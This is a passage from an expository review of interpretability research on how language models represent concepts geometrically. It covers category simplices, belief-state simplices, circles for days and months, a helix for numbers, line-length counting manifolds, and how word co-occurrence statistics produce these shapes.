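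This third comparison shows that the right angles between the original vectors do not come only from shared words, but it doesn't show that they come from the hierarchy of meanings. For example, an invented parent category, "mammal or vehicle", could contain equal numbers of words of each kind. If u and v are the average vectors for mammals and vehicles, the parent's average is (u + v)/2, and the difference between "mammal" and the parent is (u − v)/2. This difference is perpendicular to the parent's average whenever u and v have the same length. More generally, if a parent contains exactly the words of its children, its average is a weighted average of theirs. With the same weights, the inner products of the parent's average with the differences between child and parent then average to zero, whether or not the children belong together.

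A convincing test of hierarchy would therefore compare real parent categories with invented ones that combine real but unrelated categories of the same sizes. Shuffling words gives a weaker comparison because it also destroys the child categories.

### What could distinguish real categories

The similarities between categories are better evidence of hierarchy than the right angles are. Park and colleagues found that categories close together in WordNet had similar vectors. Those for mammals and birds, for example, share an "animal" component. When they shuffled the words' vectors, sibling categories were no longer similar, but parent and child categories still were because they share words.

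These similarities are evidence against repulsion as the cause of the simplices. Four charges that repelled only one another would have cosines of −1/3, and evenly spread vectors for many categories would have cosines close to 0. Sibling categories have positive cosines instead, like the vectors with a shared component in the table. The regular tetrahedron appears only when we remove that component.

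The length of a group's average vector can also separate real categories from random groups. If 100 words have an average cosine of only 0.05 with one another in the whitened space, their average vector is about 2.4 times as long as that of 100 unrelated words. A reader tested this informally in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, the first version of the criticism. Tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary also formed simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories.

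Park and colleagues did not add a random-grouping control for the simplices themselves. A valid test would estimate the corners from one set of words and measure all the distances between them using another, in the full space rather than in a three-dimensional plot. It would then compare these distances with those for random groups of the same sizes and for unrelated real categories. If the distances are no more equal than in these comparison groups, the regular shape reflects the number of dimensions and the method, not the way the model organises categories.

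*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) treats hierarchical structure as real but explains it differently, deriving it from how often words appear near one another. In word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from neighbouring words, the earlier principal components separated broad branches of WordNet and the later ones separated narrower branches. Language models showed the same pattern, and the study concludes that the hierarchy need not come from exactly perpendicular concepts.

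Park and colleagues' method is also limited to the output layer and to concepts that a single token can express. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examines how intermediate layers represent the category membership of entities that need several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth".

### A simplex of probabilities

Another kind of simplex allows a stricter test because theory predicts where every point inside it should lie. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step, and an observer has to infer the state from the tokens alone.

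The observer's belief is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. If η is the current belief, written as a row vector, the best belief after seeing token x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that the process moves from state i to state j and emits x. With three states, every belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probability for all three.

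In one of the processes, Mess3, each of the three hidden states has its own preferred letter, A, B or C. At each step, the process stays in its state with a probability of 90% and moves to each of the others with a probability of 5%. It then emits the new state's preferred letter 85% of the time and each of the other two letters 7.5% of the time. Starting from complete ignorance, an ideal observer's beliefs develop as follows:

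| Letters seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, then A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, then B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

Each new letter maps the whole triangle of beliefs onto a smaller, distorted triangle nearer to one corner. Repeating the three maps produces copies within copies, so the possible beliefs form a fractal.

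Shai and colleagues recorded the 64-dimensional final activation a for every input sequence and position, and calculated the correct belief b for each. They used linear regression to find the matrix W and constant vector c that made Wa + c closest to b on average. The predicted beliefs closely reproduced the fractal.

This method tests whether the network represents the probabilities linearly, not whether the triangle in activation space is regular. A linear map can turn any triangle into an equilateral one, and the researchers chose to draw the beliefs in an equilateral triangle. The simplex arises because probabilities add up to 1, so its appearance is no evidence that the corners repel one another.

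### Controls for the belief simplex

A regression with 64 inputs might be flexible enough to produce a fractal from unrelated data. To rule this out, Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the input sequences, which kept the target fractal but removed its connection to the activations. The regression then placed all the points near the centre of the triangle. In a second control, they fitted the regression to 20% of the data, and it reproduced the fractal about as accurately on the other 80%. The fractal also became clearer during training, as the model's prediction error fell.

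These controls do not show how much of the fit an untrained network would achieve. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) measured this for a more complicated setup with two interacting hidden processes. A regression recovered the beliefs on held-out data with an R² of at least 0.83 before training and at least 0.998 after. Even an untrained transformer's activations depend on the most recent tokens, which largely determine the belief in processes like Mess3. Training mainly adds the fine detail, so a high R² alone is weak evidence that a network has learned to track beliefs.

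Shai and colleagues also tested whether the activations contain more than the next-token probabilities. They used a process that emits two random bits followed by a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The chance of a 1 is one half for each of the first two bits, but an observer who keeps track of the position has different beliefs about the hidden state before each one. The process has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction.

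The activations of all layers together represented all these beliefs, but the final layer alone did not. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the network matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. The comparison somewhat favours beliefs, because the regression used them as its target. But if the activations had contained only next-token probabilities, the regression could not have separated beliefs that lead to the same prediction. The final layer can discard differences between such beliefs because they no longer affect the next token.

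### From small transformers to language models

Later studies found belief simplices in other networks and examined how networks build them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time, also represent beliefs linearly. In transformers, it interprets attention as moving information within the simplex. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) extends the Mess3 experiment to transformers of different sizes and notes that Shai and colleagues found weaker belief representations at some points midway through training.

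A network that tracks several processes can use a separate simplex for each instead of one large simplex for all their joint states. Three processes with three states each have 27 joint states, whose simplex would need 26 dimensions, while three separate triangles need only six. *Beliefs in feedback* reports separate representations of this kind, and altering the beliefs stored in them changed the network's output. With five interacting processes, the activations used fewer dimensions than separate simplices would need.

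In ordinary text, the hidden states are unknown, so the correct beliefs are also unknown. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) avoids this problem by giving language models sequences from a known process. It also compares the models with a simpler strategy that uses only the last few tokens. The comparison matters because, as with the untrained networks, recent tokens alone can produce activations that resemble beliefs.

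*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses more realistic data. The text looks natural, but the researchers control a hidden variable with eight states arranged in a ring. The study also distinguishes belief geometry from concept geometry. Belief geometry consists of probabilities over the eight states and forms a simplex with eight corners. Concept geometry is the arrangement of the vectors for the eight states, which might instead be a ring. Park and colleagues' animal categories belong to concept geometry, so finding belief simplices would not support their claim.

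Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief simplices in Gemma-2-9B without planting any first. His method groups autoencoder features that lie in a common subspace and fits a simplex to each group. After checking it on a small transformer with known beliefs, he applied it to Gemma-2-9B and found 13 candidate simplices with at least three corners.

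Features can form a simplex without representing beliefs, because several features can cover different parts of a region even if positions between the corners mean nothing. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact. He therefore tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicted more than any single feature did. Of the 13 candidates, three had a highly significant advantage near the corners, and four had one in the interior, where a point would represent an uncertain belief. Levinson describes these results as preliminary.

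## Circles and helices that language models compute with

A plot cannot show whether a model computes with a shape, so researchers also intervene by changing the part of an activation that encodes the shape and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Shi and colleagues grade evidence about features on a scale from showing that a feature is present in the activations to explaining the network's computation. A successful regression supports only claims near the bottom of this scale, and claims near the top require an intervention.

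Researchers have changed models' outputs by intervening on circles that represent days and months, a helix that represents numbers, and a curve that tracks position within a line of text. However, a model can use the information stored in a circle and still compute its answer in some way other than moving around that circle.

### Circles of days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features that need more than one dimension. Two coordinates do not always make a two-dimensional feature, because they may describe two unrelated things. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it in one of two ways:

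- The two parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of place names might be.
- The two parts are never active together, as with breeds of dog that each have their own direction.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it. A full circle is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other however we rotate it. For example, if the horizontal coordinate of a point on the unit circle is 1, the vertical one must be 0. Seven points on a circle fit the definition less well, because a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the data.

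Real activations never meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two indices to measure how close a feature is to being reducible. The first is the smallest statistical dependence between the two coordinates across all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a straight line.

To find candidates, they grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century on circles in the right order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two indices. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. The clearest plots usually left out the largest principal component, which measured how strongly the group was active.

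Engels and colleagues then gave three models problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is":

| Model | Day problems solved (of 49) | Month problems solved (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has both circles but did about as well as random guessing, so a model can have a circle of months and still be unable to do arithmetic with months.

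For the two larger models, the researchers fitted a map from the five largest principal components of the day's activation to a circle. This let them take a problem about Monday, replace Monday's point on the circle with Thursday's, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all problems. If the circle contains the information the model uses to find the answer, "two days from Monday" should now lead to "Saturday". In early layers, this edit changed the scores of the old and new answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a problem about Thursday. Moving the point to other positions inside and outside the circle showed that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

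The circle from the autoencoder also worked, although nobody had fitted its plane to these problems. In layer 8 of Mistral, it shifted the difference between the two answers' scores by 2.01, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted to the problems. When Engels and colleagues applied both circles in layer 6, the autoencoder's shifted the difference by 2.32 and the fitted one had almost no effect.

These interventions show that the later layers can identify the day or month in the problem from two coordinates alone. They do not rule out other copies of this information, because the averaging removed any that might have conflicted with the circle. They also do not show how the later layers add the two days.

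### Numbers on a helix

Small networks trained only on modular addition can add numbers by adding angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that language models add ordinary numbers in a similar way. They tested three models on all sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5% of these problems, Pythia-6.9B solved 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B solved 98.0%.

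In GPT-J, the activations for different numbers contained a roughly linear trend and repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100 and modelled the activation for a number a as

h(a) = a·v + Σ_T [cos(2πa/T)·c_T + sin(2πa/T)·s_T], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here v, c_T and s_T are vectors fitted to the activations. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, because the point goes round a circle while moving along a line. With four periods, four circles share the same line, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the result a generalised helix.

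They propose that the models add two numbers with the Clock algorithm, which adds the numbers' angles on each circle. For 27 + 15, a full turn is T steps, so the angles are:

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 15 | Sum of the angles | What the sum gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | the answer is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | the remainder after division by 5 is 2 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | the last digit is 2 |
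| 100 | 97.2° | 54° | 151.2° | the answer is 42 |

The circle with period 100 can identify 42 by itself, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of 10 degrees would leave every answer from 40 to 44 possible. On the circle with period 10, neighbours are 36 degrees apart, so the last digit is easier to read, and 42 is the only number from 40 to 44 that ends in 2. The linear part can distinguish 42 from 142, which has the same position on all four circles.

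Adding angles requires more than adding vectors. If A and B are the two angles, the cosine of their sum is

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and the network has to form these products or approximate them. Simply adding the two points on the circle gives a vector at the average angle, (A + B)/2, with a length that depends on the difference between A and B. Some small networks use a rival method, called the Pizza algorithm, that starts from half the summed angle. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that language models use identities like the one above, but they could not isolate this step.

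They tested the helix by giving GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, such as 63 + 15, and replacing the activation for 63 with the fitted value for 27. They then measured how much the score of 42 rose. The table gives the average rise in the best layer for different replacements:

| Replacement for the first number's activation | Rise in the correct answer's score |
|---|---|
| the real activation | 8.34 |
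| helix with four periods | 7.21 |
| the four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| the nine largest principal components | 6.13 |
| polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix restored 86% of the effect of the real activation. It did better than nine principal components, even though those came from the real activation and the helix used only the number. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. Removing the helix from the activations damaged addition about as much as removing the activations entirely, which suggests that GPT-J has no good substitute for it.

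The nine principal components restored more than the helix did on other tasks, in which GPT-J divided by 5, multiplied by 1.5 or solved a simple equation. Number activations therefore seem to contain structure beyond the helix that matters for these tasks.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention copies the helices of both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. When the researchers replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. The helix of the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

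The number helix contains some of the same shapes as the toy models. The circle with period 2 places even and odd numbers at opposite points, and the circle with period 5 places numbers at the corners of a pentagon. These shapes come from the periods, which suit a decimal number system, so they are not evidence that the numbers repel one another. The pentagon is perfectly regular only in the fitted coordinates, because the researchers defined those coordinates with sines and cosines.

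### Adding months as ordinary numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B solves "six months after August" by ordinary addition. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. A model that represents the months as a circle could also solve the problem by rotating six steps around it.

They compared problems about months, weekdays and hours with plain addition. For each kind of problem, they looked for a small subspace whose contents they could swap between prompts to change the answer predictably. In all four cases, the two inputs were available at the last token just before the neurons of layer 18, and the answer began to appear just after them. They couldn't find a circle for the resulting month or day there; it appeared only in layers 22 to 25.

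Exchanging activations between the tasks gave more direct evidence. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the relevant part of the activation for "6+8=" into a problem about months, the model tended to answer "February". This worked about as often as the model normally solves such problems. The corresponding exchanges for days and hours worked at least 40% of the time.

In the opposite direction, they inserted the activation for "six months after August" into an addition problem. The model usually answered 14 or 114. Insertions like this gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never produced a month. Sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although both correspond to September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months. The model therefore cannot be representing the sum only by its position on that circle.

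Some wrong answers also fit this explanation. Llama often failed on problems such as "twenty months after October". In 63% of the cases it got wrong, exchanging activations revealed the correct sum (30 in this example), so the model had added correctly but failed to convert the result back to a month.

The model encoded the sums in circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, like those in the number helix. Feucht and colleagues identified these circles from plain addition problems and used them to change the model's answers to problems about months, days and hours. They had to make the inserted signal ten times as strong as the original, so the circles alone may not control the later computation. They found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer, that take part in all four tasks. Different groups of these neurons handle different periods.

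The findings of Engels and colleagues are compatible with this account because they intervened on the input day, before the model had added anything. Later layers could read "Thursday" from the circle, convert it to a number and add. But the two studies used different models, so Mistral 7B might still add by rotating the circle. Changing the input day has the same effect in either case, so telling them apart requires an intervention on the intermediate result.

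### Between one day and the next

If a model represents the week as a continuous circle, a point between Monday and Tuesday should also have a meaning. Engels and colleagues saw a hint of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" was slightly closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" was slightly closer to Tuesday.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation along this curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's preferred answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours. Distances along the curve correlated with distances between the model's output probabilities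 at 0.99 for days and 0.89 for months, compared with 0.89 and 0.53 for straight-line distances.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the days of the week are seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. When they moved layer 2 activations around the circle, the output barely changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. These transitions became sharper as the effect passed through more layers. Layer 28 is close to the output of a 32-layer model, so small changes there translate almost directly into small changes in the answer.

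They also tested whether positions between neighbouring days on the circle represent the time of day. Stating a clock time shifted an activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much as clock times did. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway towards the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not as a position between two days.

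Gupta and colleagues also tested uncertainty about the day, using prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the text became less certain, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed in line with one of the two days, so they did not fill the gaps between days. In nearly 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the preceding words mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

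The sensitivity measurements are less conclusive than the tests of time and uncertainty. Part of the step pattern comes from the model's output scores for the names of the days, and researchers do not fully understand why small changes to activations have little effect in some regions. Days are discrete, so Gupta and colleagues leave open whether colours and other continuous quantities behave differently.

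### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), first published by Anthropic in October 2025, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line of text. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict when a line will break. For example, if the limit is 50 characters and the line has reached 42, " tin" still fits but " aluminum" does not. The model receives text as tokens of varying length, so it has to compute the number of characters.

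The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude predicted the breaks well at every width. The researchers then averaged the activations at each count of characters so far in the line, from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance of these averages, which formed a twisting curve, a representation manifold for the count. Although the curve twists, a linear regression predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a good linear fit does not show that a quantity lies along a single direction.

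The researchers removed the main components of the curve from an early layer and, for comparison, random subspaces of the same size. Removing the curve's components increased the model's error mostly where the next token was a line break. In the example about aluminium, they also replaced the average activation for the true count with the averages for other counts. Changing only the curve's six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

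To detect the end of a line, the model compares the current count with the width of the previous line, which it stores on a similar curve at the line-break token. An attention head multiplies the vectors from two positions by separate learned matrices and takes the inner product of the results. A simplified version with circles shows how this can detect a difference. If the count has the angle α and the width has the angle β, rotating the count by a fixed angle δ gives an inner product of

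cos(α + δ − β)

This value is largest when the width exceeds the count by δ, whatever the width is. If each quantity had only one coordinate, the head could only multiply the count by the width, and that product would not peak near the end of the line.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that act in this way. Before a head applies its matrices to the two curves, the largest cosine similarity between them is about 0.25, at equal counts and widths. Afterwards, it is close to 1, at widths slightly greater than the count. One head alone would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so several heads use different offsets, and their combined outputs distinguish all the relevant numbers of remaining characters.

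Near its end, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen position without one 91% of the time.

The researchers also inserted the string "@@" into the prose example to interfere with the counting heads, and this disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. The string marks positions in files that record changes to code, and some of these heads respond to it as they do to a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

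### Why the curve ripples

On the curve for character counts, the vectors for nearby counts are similar. As counts get further apart, the cosine similarity between their vectors becomes negative, then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and describe the curve as rippled.

The ripples appear because six dimensions are too few for 150 distinct positions. We can place the positions on a closed loop so that the range has no ends. Ideally, each position's vector would resemble its neighbours and be perpendicular to all the others, which is easy in 150 dimensions. The similarity between two vectors would then depend only on how far apart their positions are, so the principal components would be waves around the loop, as with the twelve months in the models of Prieto and colleagues.

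Keeping five dimensions leaves a constant and the waves with one and two cycles. If the ideal similarity is very narrow, these have nearly equal weight. The cosine similarity of two positions separated by an angle θ around the loop is then

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5

This is 1 for identical positions and falls to 0 when they are 72 degrees apart. It reaches −0.25 at about 104 degrees, returns to 0 at 144 degrees and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the loop. A sharp peak needs many waves, so a few can only approximate it, with ripples on either side.

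The ripples are a form of interference, since they make the vectors for distant counts slightly similar or slightly opposed. They should do little harm when an attention head compares counts with widths, because the softmax gives most of the weight to the highest score. The curve that produces the ripples also lets the model separate neighbouring counts without very long vectors, whereas a straight line would require either a huge range of lengths or very small gaps between neighbours.

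Gurnee and colleagues also reproduced the ripples in a simulation of moving points. The simulation places 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space and gives each a fixed place in a closed sequence. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on each side in the sequence and repels all the others. The researchers chose six to match a classifier's typical error in reading the count from Claude's activations. The points settle into a rippled curve, and the similarities between them show the same kind of ringing as those between the model's vectors.

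The curve bends more when the zone of attraction is narrower or there are more dimensions. With many points and a very narrow zone, the curve comes close to filling the sphere. In three dimensions, the points form a curve like the seam of a baseball, which resembles curves that other researchers have found for colours, dates and years. The simulation can get stuck in local minima, as can happen with the Thomson problem, but temporarily widening the zone of attraction usually frees it.

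The frame-theory bound from earlier implies that some distant points must overlap. For 100 unit vectors in six dimensions, the squared cosines over all ordered pairs, including each vector with itself, add up to at least 100²/6, or about 1,667. Each vector and its twelve neighbours can contribute at most 13, for a total of 1,300. The remaining pairs must contribute at least 367, so their cosines must have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2, though repulsion can make some of them negative.

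This simulation is the closest match to the Thomson problem in the research on a commercial language model, but its points are not interchangeable as Thomson's charges are. Each point attracts particular neighbours, which holds the sequence together as a curve. Gurnee and colleagues chose the forces themselves, so the simulation shows that attraction and repulsion can produce the ripples, but not that Claude's training error contains these forces.

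Their account of line breaking is incomplete too. They did not study how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, how it handles uncertainty in its count, or how it deals with several possible next words of different lengths. They chose the task partly because models do it well, which makes clean mechanisms more likely, so the mechanisms for other tasks may be messier.

Work on other models supports parts of the account. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that open models, like Claude, have autoencoder features that respond most strongly at particular positions in a line. It also finds that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeats part of the study on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and disputes some of Anthropic's results.

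*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested how well a fixed helix describes the character counts in layer 5 of another model. For counts from 20 to 300, the helix had an R² of only 0.18. Further training on the task barely changed this value, while training on the geometry itself raised it to 0.34. A helix that fits a limited range of counts may therefore describe only part of a longer, more complicated curve.

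## How the statistics of text produce circles and spheres

Changing a model's circle of months can change its answers, but this does not explain why the months form a circle. Repulsion could spread twelve vectors evenly around a ring, but it would put February next to January only by chance. The main rival explanation is that the shape copies a regularity in the training text. The toy models of Prieto and colleagues supported this explanation for the circle of months. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, extended it to years and maps.

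### A symmetry in word counts

The theory starts with word2vec. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j close together, and Pᵢ the overall probability of word i. The statistic that matters is

Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

It is 0 for two words that occur together as often as chance would predict, 2/3 for two that do so twice as often, and −2 for two that never do. Training word2vec is approximately equivalent to choosing word vectors wᵢ that minimise

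Σᵢⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)² = Σᵢⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² − 2 Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ) + constant

The first sum on the right has the form of the frame potential, so it pushes every pair of vectors towards a right angle. The second sum pulls together words that often occur together and pushes apart words that rarely do. This account therefore still includes the repulsion from the first sum, but that repulsion treats all pairs alike, so only the word counts can determine which months are next to each other.

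The best d-dimensional solution keeps the d largest positive eigenvalues of M. Each corresponding eigenvector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of every word.

Karkada and colleagues assume that for two words on a common scale, such as two months, M depends only on the distance between them. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both words by the same amount along the scale leaves M unchanged. For example, January and March should occur together as often, relative to chance, as April and June.

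They checked the assumption on 3.37 million Wikipedia articles, counting pairs of words up to 16 words apart. The value of M for two months did depend mainly on the interval between them and fell roughly exponentially as the interval grew. The same was true of years. The symmetry is not perfect, though. Wikipedia has so many articles about the two world wars that the curve of years has kinks at those dates, and "May" is out of place among the months because it is also a verb.

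### Why months close into a circle and years do not

For a cycle, translation symmetry makes the eigenvectors sines and cosines, by the same derivation as for the twelve synthetic months above. The exponential decay also fixes how strong each wave is. If positions run from −1 to 1 and the association between words decays over a distance σ, a wave that varies as cos(kx) or sin(kx) has a variance proportional to

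2σ / (1 + σ²k²)

Slower waves have smaller k and therefore more variance. On a cycle, k must be a multiple of π so that the wave joins with itself. The two slowest waves are the sine and cosine with one cycle per year, so the first two principal components show a circle. The next pair has two cycles per year and bends the circle into a saddle. If the association decays over two months, the yearly waves have about 2.6 times the variance of the half-yearly ones. The ripples that other researchers found in number and date curves are faster waves of the same kind.

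Historical years have two ends, because 1700 and 2020 are not neighbours. The waves then need not complete a whole number of cycles. When the association between years decays slowly compared with the whole range, the first two components approach

sin(πx/2) and cos(πx)

The first coordinate, sin(πx/2), rises steadily from the earliest year (x = −1) to the latest (x = 1), while the second, cos(πx), rises until the middle of the range and then falls. Since cos(πx) = 1 − 2 sin²(πx/2), the points lie on a parabola with its ends far apart. If co-occurrence decays faster with the time between years, the arch bends further, but its ends still do not meet.

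Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with activations from Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776". The months formed a loop and the years an open curve, as predicted. Some departures from the predictions had identifiable causes. Gemma processes each digit of a year as a separate token, so years with the same last two digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar activations. When the prompt was only the name of a month, "May" was out of place in every layer. When the longer prompt made clear that "May" was a month, "May" moved into place on the circle in later layers. The theory of word vectors does not cover this use of context.

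The predictions also failed to match the overall size of the curves in word vectors. The derivation assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the Wikipedia matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive. The wavelengths and the relative sizes of the waves still agreed with the theory.

### Removing the months' own statistics

If the circle depended only on how often pairs of months occur together, removing that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues set Pᵢⱼ to its chance value for every pair of months, which makes those entries of M zero. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they edited the table of statistics directly. Deleting the sentences would also have changed how often months occur with other words.

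In word vectors with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The inner products between the vectors even came close to the values that the researchers had removed.

Other words supplied the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while the opposite is true of "beach". Karkada and colleagues describe this with a latent variable, a quantity that affects the text without appearing in it directly. Here it is the time of year, t. Word i has a preferred time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

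P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is largest at zero and falls as the season moves away from tᵢ. If words depend on each other only through the season, two words occur together more often when their preferred times are close. Translation symmetry then follows from the model and no longer has to be an assumption.

The latent variable also explains why the circle remains after the edit. If the use of N words varies with the seasons, the eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow in proportion to N, but the edit changes only the 12 × 12 entries for pairs of months. With enough seasonal words, the edit hardly affects the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

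This effect requires the vectors to have fewer dimensions than there are words. In the idealised theory, vectors with as many dimensions as words would reproduce every entry of M, including the new zeros, and the circle would disappear. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the vectors can keep only the strongest patterns, so they fill in the months using patterns from the rest of the vocabulary.

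Karkada and colleagues repeated the test with small tables that contained only the months and a few other words. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the words "one" to "seventeen" were not. The researchers had picked the seasonal words because their vectors were related to those of the months, which made them more likely to work. The test shows that a few words can be enough to recover the order, but the experiment with the full vocabulary is better evidence that ordinary text contains enough such words.

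All these edits changed the statistics behind word vectors. Karkada and colleagues did not retrain a language model on altered text, so the evidence for Gemma is a match between predicted and observed shapes.

### Maps and dates

The theory also accounts for an earlier result. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, people, works and news headlines through Llama-2 models. They then fitted linear functions that predicted each item's coordinates or date from the activation at its last token. The table gives the accuracy for the largest model on items left out of the fit:

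| Items | What the linear function predicted | R² |
|---|---|---|
| places around the world | latitude and longitude | 0.911 |
| places in the United States | latitude and longitude | 0.864 |
| places in New York City | latitude and longitude | 0.359 |
| historical figures | year of death | 0.835 |
| songs, films and books | release date | 0.885 |
| news headlines | publication date | 0.746 |

A linear function could fit places' coordinates well even if the model had no map. If the model had a separate feature for each country, the function could assign every country its average latitude and longitude. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the fit. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. In the largest model, this share rose from 7% to 16% when the place's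 country was left out, compared with 50% for random guessing. The left-out countries tended to appear in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model had learned positions, since features for larger regions could produce the same result.

They presented their findings as evidence that language models learn more than superficial statistics. But Karkada and colleagues could also read years from word vectors, which contain only co-occurrence statistics. A linear readout works because the slowest wave is almost a straight line. For x between −1 and 1, a multiple of sin(πx/2) accounts for 98.6% of the variance of x. Word vectors for the US states also varied slowly across the map, as did Gemma's activations. A readable map or timeline therefore doesn't settle whether a model has learned more than superficial statistics.

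As with the character counts, a representation can be curved even when a linear fit is good. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted smooth functions of the release date to a smaller Llama-2 model's activations on the same data and found that the dates formed a curve.

### A sphere of stars

The night sky is a test case in which the data lie on a sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a representation of it in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 objects: the 85 brightest stars, all 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They put each object in 25 unfinished sentences about its neighbours, such as "in the night sky X is not far from".

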